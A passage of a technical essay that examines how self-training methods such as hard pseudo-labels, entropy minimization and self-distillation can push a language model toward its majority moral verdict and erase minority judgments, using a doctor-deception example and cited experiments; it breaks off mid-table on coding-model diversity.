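# Confirmation bias in self-training and the loss of minority moral judgments

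## Self-training and what it does to a minority judgment

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on answers that the model itself produced. Researchers first used it when labels were scarce. They had a few examples that people had marked with the right answer and many more that nobody had marked, and they let the model mark the rest. Developers now apply the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When a question has a known answer, anyone can check whether the model improved. Moral questions are harder to check, and on many of them a model gives one verdict most of the time and the opposite verdict the rest of the time. Training the model on its own output may make the rarer verdict even rarer, or remove it, without anyone having decided that it was mistaken.

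### How a model comes to have a distribution of verdicts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature adjusts the odds of each draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities as computed, and lower settings shift the odds toward the likelier tokens. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different replies.

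One question recurs throughout: may a doctor lie to a dying patient to spare the patient distress? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers it 100 times and concludes "permissible" in 60 replies and "wrong" in 40. "Permissible" is then the majority judgment and "wrong" the minority judgment.

Real replies run to sentences or paragraphs, so somebody has to sort them into verdicts before counting. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, set out a procedure for this. They define the likelihood of an action *a* in a scenario *x* as the total probability of all replies that express a preference for it:

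p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every reply *s* that means *a*.

Nobody can list every such reply, so they estimated the sum by sampling at temperature 1 and used a set of rules to assign each reply to one of two actions. For each of 680 ambiguous scenarios, they drew ten replies to each of six forms of the question (three templates, with the two actions in either order) and averaged the share of replies assigned to each action. The 28 models in that survey are out of date, but researchers still use the approach. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight newer models rate 78 dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They could read the probability of each digit directly for seven of the models, but these probabilities were not available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they drew 20 replies per question.

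A common summary of such a distribution is its entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when the verdicts share it equally. With logarithms to base 2, the doctor example has an entropy of 0.97 out of a possible 1, and an 80/20 split would have 0.72.

### Self-training and pseudo-labels

*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the classical procedure. A classifier learns from the labeled examples, then predicts labels for the unlabeled ones. If its confidence in a prediction, meaning the probability it assigns to that label, passes some threshold, the prediction joins the training set as though a person had supplied it. A new classifier learns from the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until no unlabeled examples remain or none pass the threshold.

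A prediction used in this way, as if it were a correct label, is called a pseudo-label. The simplest rule, which Lee proposed for neural networks in *Pseudo-Label*, is to pick the class with the highest predicted probability. This gives a hard pseudo-label, which is a single answer. A soft pseudo-label keeps a probability for each answer. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that soft labels worked better in their image-recognition experiments. For the doctor question, the hard label is "permissible" and the soft label is 0.6 and 0.4. The hard label loses the minority verdict before any training begins.

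With language models, developers usually choose pseudo-labels by vote. They sample several solutions to a problem and treat the most frequent final answer as correct, as *Better, Faster* (2026) does for problems without an answer key. Under any selection rule, a mistaken pseudo-label that gets through counts as much in training as a correct one. When the model learns from it and becomes more confident in the mistake, researchers call this confirmation bias. A strict confidence threshold offers some protection, though Amini and colleagues point out that a very high one relies heavily on a confidence score that may itself be biased.

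### Three senses of "majority"

So far the majority verdict has meant the most frequent one among samples of a single question, but it could also mean the most confident one. The two are the same if the model replies with a single word at temperature 1, because in the long run each verdict's frequency matches its probability. They can differ when the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. For example, two thirds of its reasoning passages might focus on the patient's fear and end in "permissible" with probability 0.9, while the remaining third focus on trust and end in "wrong" with near certainty. The model would then answer "permissible" 60% of the time (two thirds of 0.9), but its most confident verdict would be "wrong". Rewarding the most frequent answer would push this model toward "permissible", while keeping only the most confident answers would push it toward "wrong".

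A model's confidence is also separate from how extreme its verdicts are. Among the models Wang and Koch compared, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the endpoints of the scale most often but had the lowest confidence in its choices, about 0.69.

Finally, "majority" can refer to the verdict that prevails across similar cases. Suppose the model considers twenty cases of deception at the bedside, such as a doctor concealing a medication error or exaggerating a drug's chances. It answers "wrong" in seventeen and "permissible" in three, including the case of the dying patient. "Permissible" is then the majority judgment on that question but a minority judgment among similar cases. This matters because self-training methods rely on an assumption Amini and colleagues call smoothness, that two examples in the same dense region of the data should have the same label. The assumption is usually safe for pictures of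 cats, but people disagree precisely about whether a lie to a dying patient belongs with the seventeen cases judged wrong.

### Three kinds of moral contradiction

A 60/40 split on one wording may reflect uncertainty rather than a contradiction. Scherrer and colleagues measure uncertainty within a wording separately from disagreement between wordings.

A model contradicts itself most plainly when its verdict changes with the order or wording of one question. Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, write the consistency requirement as M(x, y) = M(y, x), meaning that model M should choose the same action whichever option comes first. The twelve models they tested, now old, met it on average 84.8% of the time in clear cases and 60.7% in ambiguous ones. Some of the inconsistency came from a preference for a position in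 the list, or for the letter A or B. The problem persists, at least in small models. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested Google's Gemma-4 4B on ambiguous scenarios and found that reversing the options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of pairs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to other changes that add no moral evidence, such as moving the instructions within the prompt. Since the order of the options has no moral weight, one of two such conflicting verdicts must be dropped, but the conflict doesn't show which one.

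Verdicts on similar cases can also clash. A model might permit a lie to a dying patient and condemn the same lie, told for the same reason, to a patient with a year to live. These verdicts contradict each other only if the difference in life expectancy is morally irrelevant, which a defender of both would deny. *SaGE* (2024) defines moral consistency as preserving non-contradictory values across different types of situations, which covers such cases. But it tests only whether a model follows the same rule of thumb in scenarios that are equivalent in meaning, which are close to rewordings of each other.

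In the remaining kind, the model's judgment about a case conflicts with a principle it affirms. For example, it says that doctors must never deceive patients, then calls a particular deception by a doctor permissible. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) used a similar scenario, in which someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. They put it to three open models under three framings that all appealed to duty, translated the replies into formal logic and looked for conflicts between pairs of replies. They found conflicts in seven of nine pairs (78%), which is a small sample. Their worked example is also rather weak evidence, because both replies hedge and lean toward compassion, and they conflict only in how they describe what the answer depends on.

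A clash with a principle does not prove that the verdict on a case is wrong, because principles conflict with each other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a formal test for such conflicts to select dilemmas from classic novels. A candidate passed if a logic solver confirmed that the situation was compatible with each of two duties but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The doctor's case also passes if the patient asks outright and silence would give the answer away, because the doctor can then be honest or spare the patient distress, but not both. Philosophers who practice reflective equilibrium adjust judgments and principles to each other until they fit, and they may revise either one.

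### Absorption and correction

Suppose the model then trains on its own verdicts and afterwards answers "permissible" 99 times in 100. Training has moved probability from "wrong" to "permissible", and the numbers change in the same way whether it corrected a poorly supported verdict or removed a minority judgment that had merit and deserved to survive. Merit here means how well reasons, or some standard independent of the model's own rates and confidence, support a verdict.

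In mathematics, the standard is an answer key, which is easy to get and shows when absorption has occurred. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which training rewards agreement with the vote and the most popular answer is wrong. Only samples with that wrong answer earn the reward, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

The doctor's case has no such answer key. Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, observe that people often condemn doctors who lie outright and judge other forms of deception more gently, so "wrong" is not an unusual verdict. Doctors also disagree about what counts as deception. *Can deceiving patients be morally acceptable?* reports that some regard withholding a terminal prognosis as being "economical with the truth", while others call it deception. Wang and Koch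 hold that moral dilemmas have no ground truth. The risk exists even if they are wrong, because both verdicts may have merit, and a model that gives each some weight could then reflect the reasons better than one that is certain. But anyone who thinks that no moral verdict is ever better supported than another will see no difference between absorbing a minority verdict and correcting an error.

### The argument and what would test it

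Moral consistency training is any training that rewards a model for verdicts that agree with one another across wordings, across similar cases, or between cases and principles. The worry about it rests on three premises:

1. Self-generated targets favor the initial lean, the answer that a model favors before self-training starts.
2. Moral consistency training takes its targets from the model.
3. The initial lean reflects frequency and confidence, not merit.

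If all three hold, moral consistency training settles contradictions in favor of the more frequent or more confident verdict, whatever its merit.

Premise 1 gains support when a model trained only on its own output becomes more likely to give the majority answer. It loses support if the split stays the same, as it should when a model that answers "permissible" 60% of the time and "wrong" 40% of the time trains once on 100 replies in exactly that ratio. Each "permissible" reply raises the log-odds of that verdict in proportion to 0.4, the probability it still lacks, and each "wrong" reply lowers them in proportion to 0.6. Sixty times 0.4 equals forty times 0.6, so the changes cancel. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) gives the general result that the expected gradient is zero, and tests it on a small language model with factual questions. Under common settings,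 which train on each sampled answer twice and exclude unlikely tokens, the entropy of the model's output fell by 60% over four rounds. Without the repeated training and the token cutoff, entropy stayed flat, though the researchers ran that version only once. We therefore need to check how each method turns the distribution into training targets. A minority answer that overtakes the majority would be stronger evidence against the premise because, as *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, concentrating probability on a model's existing answers cannot make a wrong majority right.

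The evidence for premise 2 is how developers build the training. In the method of De Kuthy, Meurers and colleagues, which fits the premise, the model writes eight arguments about a dilemma and compares them in pairs, and its preferences become the reward. Targets from human judges, a fixed answer key or an independent model would count against the premise. This method is still an awkward middle case, because the model rates the quality of arguments and not how common their verdicts are, so its targets come from the model but not obviously from the majority.

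Premise 3 amounts to the claim that frequency and confidence are poor guides to merit. Verdicts that depend on which option comes first support it, and so, more loosely, does the finding in *SaGE* that accuracy and consistency are not directly related. A reliable link between confidence and some independent standard would be evidence against it, and on factual questions a partial link exists. Before any self-training, the model that Sumit and colleagues used ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes that, for problems with checkable answers, self-made labels can replace verification when errors are sparse and specific to single questions, but should fail when many questions share an error, as with popular misconceptions. To run the same check on moral verdicts, researchers need a standard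 chosen without regard to how often the model gives each verdict, such as the accepted moral of a fable or the considered judgment of a panel. If majority verdicts did better than minority ones on such a standard across many questions, much of what looks like absorption would be correction.

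## Pseudo-labels and entropy minimization on a single question

A few lines of algebra can show whether a training method favors the model's initial lean on a single yes/no question. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to "permissible" in the case of the dying patient, and let z = log(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds, using natural logarithms. The log-odds are zero at an even split, positive when the model favors "permissible" and negative when it favors "wrong".

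Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the target. Each step moves z in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss and to a setting called the learning rate, η. A real network changes z only by adjusting parameters that many questions share. The algebra ignores this sharing, which matters a great deal in the experiments.

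### The update rules

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss. If the target probability of "permissible" is y, one training step adds η(y − p) to z. When a person supplies the label, y is 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "wrong". Self-training uses the same formula but calculates y from p.

With a hard pseudo-label, y is 1 whenever p is above one half, so the step adds η(1 − p) to z. If the model favors "wrong", y is 0 and the step subtracts ηp, which is the same rule with the verdicts swapped. Each step raises the probability of the leading verdict, but by less as that probability approaches 1.

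With a soft pseudo-label, y equals p and the step is zero, for the same reason that training on 100 replies in an exact 60/40 ratio left the split unchanged. This holds only if the developer does not sharpen the label. A common way to sharpen a label is to square both probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, which turns 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.69 and 0.31. The target is then more one-sided than the model's own probabilities, and training moves the model toward the majority verdict.

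Entropy minimization trains the model to be more certain without using labels. It uses the entropy H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) as the loss. The slope of H with respect to p is −z, where z is the log-odds of p, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). A gradient descent step with learning rate η therefore adds η·z·p(1 − p) to z, which pushes z further from zero in the direction it already leans. At an even split, z is zero and doesn't change, but this equilibrium is unstable. Near it, each step multiplies z by about 1 + η/4, so even a slight lean grows.

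In the doctor example p is 0.60 and z is 0.405. With η = 1, the rules give:

| Training target | Added to z in the first step | p after one step | p after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-label | 0.400 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Entropy minimization | 0.097 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Soft pseudo-label, unsharpened | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Entropy minimization starts slowly and then nearly catches up with hard labeling, because its steps are largest when p is about 0.82. For a question split 51/49, the hard label adds 0.49 to z, while entropy minimization adds only 0.01. Hard labeling therefore trains the model on a near-tie almost as if the model had settled it, while entropy minimization has little effect until something else moves the model away from the tie.

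Suppose that "permissible" is the right verdict by a standard independent of the model. One step with the hard label takes p from 0.60 to 0.69, and the cross-entropy loss against the right verdict falls from 0.51 to 0.37. If the right verdict is instead "wrong", the same step from 0.60 to 0.69 raises that loss from 0.92 to 1.17. One step of entropy minimization takes p to 0.62 in both cases. The updates contain η, z and p, none of which depends on which verdict is right.

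If a person had labeled the question "wrong", y would have been 0, and a single step would have subtracted 0.6 from z and brought p down to 0.45. Hard pseudo-labels and entropy minimization can never push p below 0.5 on an isolated question, however many steps are taken, because both preserve the sign of z. The premise that self-generated targets favor the initial lean therefore holds for these two methods on a single question, but not for unsharpened soft labels. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, cite a theoretical result that unifies pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

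### Training on early mistakes

Arazo and colleagues tested such rules on thousands of images at once. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they kept the labels of 500 images and removed the rest. The network trained on the labeled images for ten passes, then began to label the others itself. After each pass, its latest predictions became the soft labels for the next. Because soft labels give little guidance, the researchers added an entropy term to concentrate each one on a single class. Another term penalized the network for putting every image in the same class.

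This basic version fitted its own labels well but misclassified 52.4% of the validation images. A network trained only on the 500 true labels did better, with a test error of about 44%, although it also used extra data augmentation, so the comparison is rough. The basic version's certainty in its wrong answers rose steeply during training.

Two changes helped. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of examples, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets a label in the same proportions. This discourages extreme confidence in any answer, and it cut the error to 32.1%. The second put at least 16 truly labeled images in every batch of 100, up from about one, and cut the error to 35.1% on its own. Together, the two changes cut it to 13.7%. With 4,000 true labels instead of 500, the basic version's error was only 11.4%, so mistakes in the network's own labels did the most harm when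 there were few true labels to counter them.

Mixup rests on the assumption that the network is generally overconfident, and it slows the growth of a mistaken lean without supplying any reason to reverse it. Adding true labels brings in a y that does not come from p. Someone training a model on contested moral questions could adopt something like mixup, but would need to decide whose verdicts count as true labels before adding any.

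### Confidence thresholds

Suppose a method trains only on predictions with a confidence above 0.9. It excludes the doctor question, at 0.60, so neither verdict on that question gains directly. It includes a question that the model answers "wrong" with probability 0.95, and training on the hard label "wrong" adds only 0.05η to the log-odds of that verdict. A strict threshold therefore applies small steps to questions on which the minority judgment is already rare.

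The protection for low-confidence judgments may not last. Training on the confident questions changes parameters that the doctor question also uses. If those changes raise "permissible" above 0.9, the question enters the training set with "permissible" as its label, and the minority verdict's remaining probability starts to shrink too. Meanwhile, the training set contains only questions on which the model already strongly favored one answer. Niu and colleagues note that filtering by confidence can discard useful hard examples when confidence is poorly calibrated, meaning that it does not match how often the model is right. Among moral questions, those that fail the threshold would include dilemmas with strong reasons on both sides, and training would not use the model's uncertainty about them.

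The order in which items pass the threshold also matters. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested FlexMatch, a method that selects confident predictions as pseudo-labels, on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but accuracy dropped abruptly with 2. After the first 25 or so of 200 training iterations, the method made only slight corrections to wrong labels. When the researchers mixed in better labels, obtained by grouping nearby points, for five passes at different stages of training, the better labels helped most at the start. Early selections therefore had a lasting influence, even though the model has the least information when it makes them.

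### Entropy minimization after deployment

Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimization in 2004 as a supplement to training on labeled data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) uses it without labels to adapt a trained image classifier to unfamiliar images, such as photographs with snow or digital noise. For each batch of images, the method first recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. It then adjusts a small set of scale and shift parameters, less than 1% of the total, to make the predictions more certain.

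They trusted certainty because they had observed that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct. The results mostly supported this. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the unadapted network had an error of 40.8%. Recalculating the averages and spreads reduced this to 17.3%, and entropy minimization reduced it further to 14.3%, slightly better than the 15.7% for pseudo-labels with a tuned confidence threshold. Entropy minimization accounted for a small part of the total gain, but it did correct errors.

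Entropy minimization can correct a wrong prediction even though the update has no term for the right answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They rely on the shared parameters to prevent this. An adjustment that makes most of a batch more certain can move a few images to a different class, much like averaging across similar cases. This works if the confident predictions are mostly right. In a transfer from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the method raised the network's error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

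### Collapse toward one answer

The worst outcome of entropy minimization is collapse, in which the network gives almost every input the same answer. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) observed this in *COME* on images with heavy snow. Accuracy improved briefly, then fell steadily while the network grew more certain. By the end, the method of Wang and colleagues had lowered accuracy on these images from 24.5% to 10.5%, although it raised average accuracy across fifteen kinds of corruption from 39.8% to 52.8%. Discarding the least certain images before each update did not prevent the collapse.

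Zhang and colleagues also examined confidence on a test set where half of the images belonged to none of the classes the network knew. After entropy minimization, the network's confidence was almost the same for correct predictions, mistakes and images that had no correct class, so it indicated very little about accuracy. A developer who plans to use confidence as evidence of merit would therefore have to measure it before this kind of training.

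Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace the failure to a lean that exists before any adaptation. They trained a network to tell normal tissue from tumors on microscope images from one hospital, then adapted it to images from others, where the staining and scanners differ. They also ran the experiment on ordinary photographs with artificial fog. The shares of images that the network assigned to one class, before and after entropy minimization, were as follows:

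| Images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

About half of the images from hospital 5 showed tumors, and after adaptation the network identified none of them. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to how the network arranges images internally. Images of the same class usually form a cluster, and a fixed boundary separates the clusters. The change of hospital had moved more than half of the tumor images across the boundary, into the cluster of normal images. Entropy minimization tightens existing clusters, so it drew the remaining tumor images into that cluster too.

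At hospital 4, though, a lean of 63 to 37 shrank almost to the true proportions. This is consistent with the update rule, because the table counts predictions across many images while the rule concerns the probabilities for one. The network can become more certain about nearly every image even as its predicted labels for some of them change. Similarly, for moral judgments, the majority across cases does not have to grow when the majority on a single question does. The examples suggest that a large initial lean is dangerous and a moderate one may be harmless, but there are too few to show how large a lean must be to cause harm.

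### Remedies and what they assume about confidence

Zhang and colleagues let the network assign some of its belief to "I do not know" instead of to a class, and keep this share close to what it was before adaptation. This limits the network's confidence, with a lower limit for images about which the original network was less certain. The method raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2%, and accuracy on the snow images to 58.7%. Nearly all of the average gain came from keeping the share close to its original value, and the "I do not know" option did not help without this constraint. The method assumes that the original network was uncertain about the right things. Applied to moral questions, it would help preserve a 60/40 split as an expression of doubt, but it would give little protection to a well-supported verdict that the model had confidently rejected from the start.

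Nielen and colleagues address the lean across images. They weight each image by the inverse of its predicted class's share, so that every predicted class contributes equally to the loss. In their main comparison on the tissue images, average accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with ordinary entropy minimization and 96.5% with the weighting, and the weighted model did not collapse on any pair of hospitals. But equal weights suit data in which the classes are about equally common, as normal tissue and tumors were in this dataset.

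For the twenty cases of deception at the bedside, seventeen judged "wrong" and three "permissible", this weighting would give each "permissible" case a weight of 3.33 and each "wrong" case a weight of 0.59. That would protect the three exceptions from the influence of the other seventeen, but it implicitly assumes that deception at the bedside is permissible about half the time. Within the case of the dying patient, it would suppress the minority judgment faster. The weighted loss is still entropy, so the push toward "permissible" on that question would be more than three times as strong, and the 40% of replies that say "wrong" would disappear sooner.

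As the update rule shows, entropy minimization raises the probability of the leading answer whether or not it is correct. To address this, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, insert a small extra layer just before the classifier, which gives two predictions for each image, one with the layer and one without. Training lowers the entropy of the prediction with the layer and penalizes its distance from the other prediction, which is held fixed during that step. The penalty is meant to limit the gains in confidence that such a simple layer can produce, which they expect to come mainly from crude shortcuts, such as favoring one class for every image.

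Their most demanding test adapted networks only on images they had initially misclassified, then measured accuracy on the full set. Averaged over five networks and four types of corruption, accuracy was 29.0% before adaptation, 21.7% after adaptation with the method of Wang and colleagues, and 52.0% after adaptation with ZeroSiam. At most 29 of those 52 points can come from images the networks already classified correctly, so at least 23% of the images must have changed from wrong to right.

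This is strong evidence that self-training can do more than entrench what the model already favors. It probably helped because the networks had learned the classes from human labels on clean photographs, and a single adjustment could partly undo the distortion that noise or fog caused in their answers for many images. The closest moral parallel is a verdict distorted by odd wording. It is less clear what a similar adjustment would recover if the model remains divided about the dying patient under every wording.

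Chen and colleagues also tested inputs with no right answer by adapting networks to pure random noise and then to foggy photographs. For one earlier entropy-based method, training for certainty on the noise cut accuracy on the photographs from 67.3% to 27.2%, while ZeroSiam stayed near 72%. If some moral dilemmas have no single right verdict, training a model to be certain about them could likewise affect its judgment on questions that do have one, though we can't infer the size of such an effect from image experiments.

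### Language models

There is less evidence for language models. Chen and colleagues applied several of these methods to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, while it worked on mathematics problems. The methods lowered the entropy of its predicted tokens and left most of its parameters fixed. With plain entropy minimization, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.0% on one set of problems and fell from 25.0% to 24.2% on another. The average over four sets rose from 24.6% to 25.4%. ZeroSiam reached an average of 28.6%, but well over half of its gain came from a competition exam with 30 problems, on which the model went from one correct answer to four.

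These effects are small, and Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show how the split between competing answers changed. Token entropy also differs from verdict entropy. A model can become more certain of its phrasing while still reaching "permissible" 60% of the time. But some tokens determine which argument the reply makes. In the example where two thirds of the reasoning passages are about the patient's fear and one third are about trust, lowering the entropy of each token separately would make the passages about fear more common. The verdict "permissible" would therefore become more common too, even though the passages about trust end in the more confident verdict.

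## Self-distillation and the averaging of similar cases

Self-distillation trains a new copy of a model on the old one's predictions. This can shift a verdict even with unsharpened soft labels, which would leave the verdict on an isolated question unchanged. Developers usually regularize training by penalizing complicated functions, so the copy learns a smoothed version of the old predictions. A case that stands out from its neighbors then gets a score closer to theirs. Its neighbors are the cases that the model represents with similar internal numbers, whether or not a person would call them morally alike.

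### Repeated averaging

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, calculated how far each case moves. They kept a network's features fixed, meaning the numbers it uses to represent an input, and trained only the final layer, with a penalty on large weights. They assumed that examples of the same true class have feature correlation *c* and that examples of different classes have a lower correlation *d*. Using a straight-line approximation for the step that turns scores into probabilities, they found that the prediction for a training example after *t* rounds is

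aᵗ × (its own given label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × (average given label in its true class) + (1 − bᵗ) × (equal probability for every class).

The first round trains on the given labels, and each later round trains on the previous round's predictions. Because a and b both lie between 0 and 1 and a is smaller, weight shifts over the rounds from the example's own label to the average of its class. After many rounds both terms approach zero and every class gets nearly equal probability, so a verdict can change without the model ever becoming more certain.

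The weight a equals (1 − c) / (1 − c + K²nλ), for K classes with n examples each and a penalty of strength λ. An example's own label therefore counts for less when the penalty is stronger or when the model's representations of the examples in its class are more similar.

Jeong and Chung gave a random wrong label to 80% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy rose from 42.74% after ordinary training to 45.25% in round four of self-distillation. With 70% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 51.17% to 52.88% in round two and then stopped improving.

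An earlier paper, *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020), describes the same process as regularization that grows stronger with each round. It studies models that predict numbers and breaks the training labels down into patterns across the examples, each with a strength D that depends on how similar the examples are. Each round multiplies a pattern by D / (D + r), where r is the weight of the regularization penalty. A pattern that many similar examples share has a large D and survives almost intact, while one that sets a single example apart from close neighbors has a small D and shrinks quickly. A few rounds can reduce overfitting, but further rounds remove patterns the model needs. Eventually the labels become so small that a function equal to zero everywhere fits them well enough, and the solution collapses to that function.

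### Five similar cases

For example, a model might score five cases in which a doctor lies to a patient about a prognosis, where 0 means "permissible" and 1 means "wrong". It gives four cases a 0 and one a 1, so the group mean is 0.2. Each round then replaces a case's score with the average of that score and the group mean, which corresponds to a = 0.5 and b = 1 in the formula.

| Round | Each of the four cases | Fifth case |
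|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.30 |

The fifth verdict flips in round two, when its score falls below 0.5. If the group had split three to two, the dissenting verdicts would have lasted until round three.

The mean probability of "wrong" across the five cases stays at 0.2, but that probability has spread from one case, where "wrong" was certain, to all five, where it is now the minority judgment. Someone who samples replies would still see "wrong" about a fifth of the time, but no longer specifically for the case that prompted it, and the leading verdict is not "wrong" in any of the five cases.

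The result changes if the developer uses hard labels, rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the next round. The fifth case's 0.60 then becomes 1 again, and its verdict survives indefinitely. But if each round keeps only 30% of a case's own score, the fifth case drops to 0.44 in round one, rounds to 0 and stays there.

### Slips and justified exceptions

The fifth verdict may have been an error. Perhaps the five cases are the same in every respect that matters, and the model answered "wrong" once because of the order of the options. If so, averaging corrected the error using information from the other four cases.

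The fifth patient might instead have asked for the truth so that she could arrange care for her children. That is a reason to judge this lie differently, and the verdict "wrong" may have been well supported. If the model's features barely represent her request, the case is still close to the other four, and averaging erases a justified exception by again lowering its score from 1 to 0.6 to 0.4.

The two readings differ in whether they assume that examples with the same correct answer look more alike to the model than examples with different correct answers. Jeong and Chung build this assumption into their proof by making feature correlation depend on the true class. If it holds for the fifth patient, her case resembles other lies that are wrong, so self-distillation averages its label with theirs and the verdict stays the same. They checked the assumption on CIFAR-100, where the true classes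 are known, but it can't be checked that way on disputed moral cases, which have no known correct answers.

The formula of Mobahi and colleagues shows roughly how much a weakly represented difference matters. Suppose the verdicts are −1 and +1, the four permissible cases have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and r stays at 0.02 (in the original analysis it changes from round to round). If the fifth case also has a similarity of 0.9 to the others, its verdict flips in round two. If the model represents the patient's request strongly enough to lower that similarity to 0.5, the verdict lasts until round ten. A justified exception therefore survives longer when the model better represents what justifies it. Its survival can also depend on the number of rounds, which a developer might choose for unrelated reasons.

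Machine-learning researchers know this problem from ordinary labeled data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorize labels that seem useless, because they are its only information about rare and atypical cases. But the model may then memorize errors too, since *SoK* (2023) notes that mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare groups. Smoothing strong enough to remove the errors will tend to remove the exceptions too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives the example of a crab labeled "lobster", which should be relabeled, and an unusual-looking crab with the right label, which should be left as it is. Anyone who knows crabs can tell the two apart by looking at the picture, but for the fifth patient, somebody has to ask what distinguishes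 her case and whether it matters.

Such distinctions are common in moral judgment. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) presents a dataset of over 1.2 million entries for 116,000 actions, giving contexts that make an action more or less acceptable and the reasons why. Its creators built it by iterative self-distillation and report that the small model they trained in the process became better at generating valid and diverse contexts. So self-distillation need not blur moral distinctions when the task is to state them.

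Rarity alone does not guarantee that a judgment will be lost, either. *Teacher's pet* (2021) reports tests of distillation on image collections in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Distillation lowered accuracy on the hardest classes in the versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but raised it on the hardest class in the version of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A likely explanation is that a model can learn some classes from only a few examples.

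### How much of the benefit is noise removal

In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) examined why self-distillation improves accuracy. Their data consist of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class, with some training labels flipped at random. A simple classifier draws a straight boundary between the clouds, and a new copy then trains on its predictions. They calculated the error with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, and confirmed the formulas with simulations.

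With clean labels, one round of self-distillation reduced the error by less than 0.4%. Soft labels also show how close each case is, but that information contributed little here. The gains were much larger with noisy labels, and hard pseudo-labels achieved almost as much as soft ones. With 40% of the labels flipped and plenty of data, three rounds brought the error nearly to what clean labels would have given. On photographs of cats and dogs, also with 40% of the labels flipped, the gain was about 5% for moderately sized datasets.

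Hard pseudo-labels can remove noise because the first classifier already disagrees with many of the flipped labels it trained on. Its boundary follows the bulk of the data, and the next copy learns from the boundary instead of from the flipped labels. This is good evidence that self-distillation corrects slips, at least when they are random and outnumbered. (Errors that many cases share are a harder problem.)

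Some points in the same setup resemble justified exceptions. Because the clouds overlap, these points fall on the other class's side of the boundary, and the classifier mislabels them even if their original labels were right. Overall accuracy still improves because the process corrects more labels than it spoils, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss the spoiled labels.

Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping early. With very strong regularization and too little data relative to the spread of the clouds, continuing the rounds indefinitely brings the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. When the classes are unequal in size, repeated rounds can also shift the boundary until the classifier puts most points in one class. Fixing the boundary's offset at an early value largely prevented this. The bedside deceptions are also split unequally, seventeen to three,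 and that split may be correct.

### Rare outputs in language models

Experiments with language models rarely measure moral verdicts, but programming is a useful comparison because a task can have many correct solutions and automatic tests can confirm each one. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, through five rounds of self-distillation. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 tasks, and a new copy trained on all 4,656 of them, including the failures. They then sampled 64 programs for each of 500 other tasks.

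| Measure | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that pass | 37.94% | 41.45% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | 72.0% | 70.4% |
| Different correct program structures per task | 12.8 | 8.5 |

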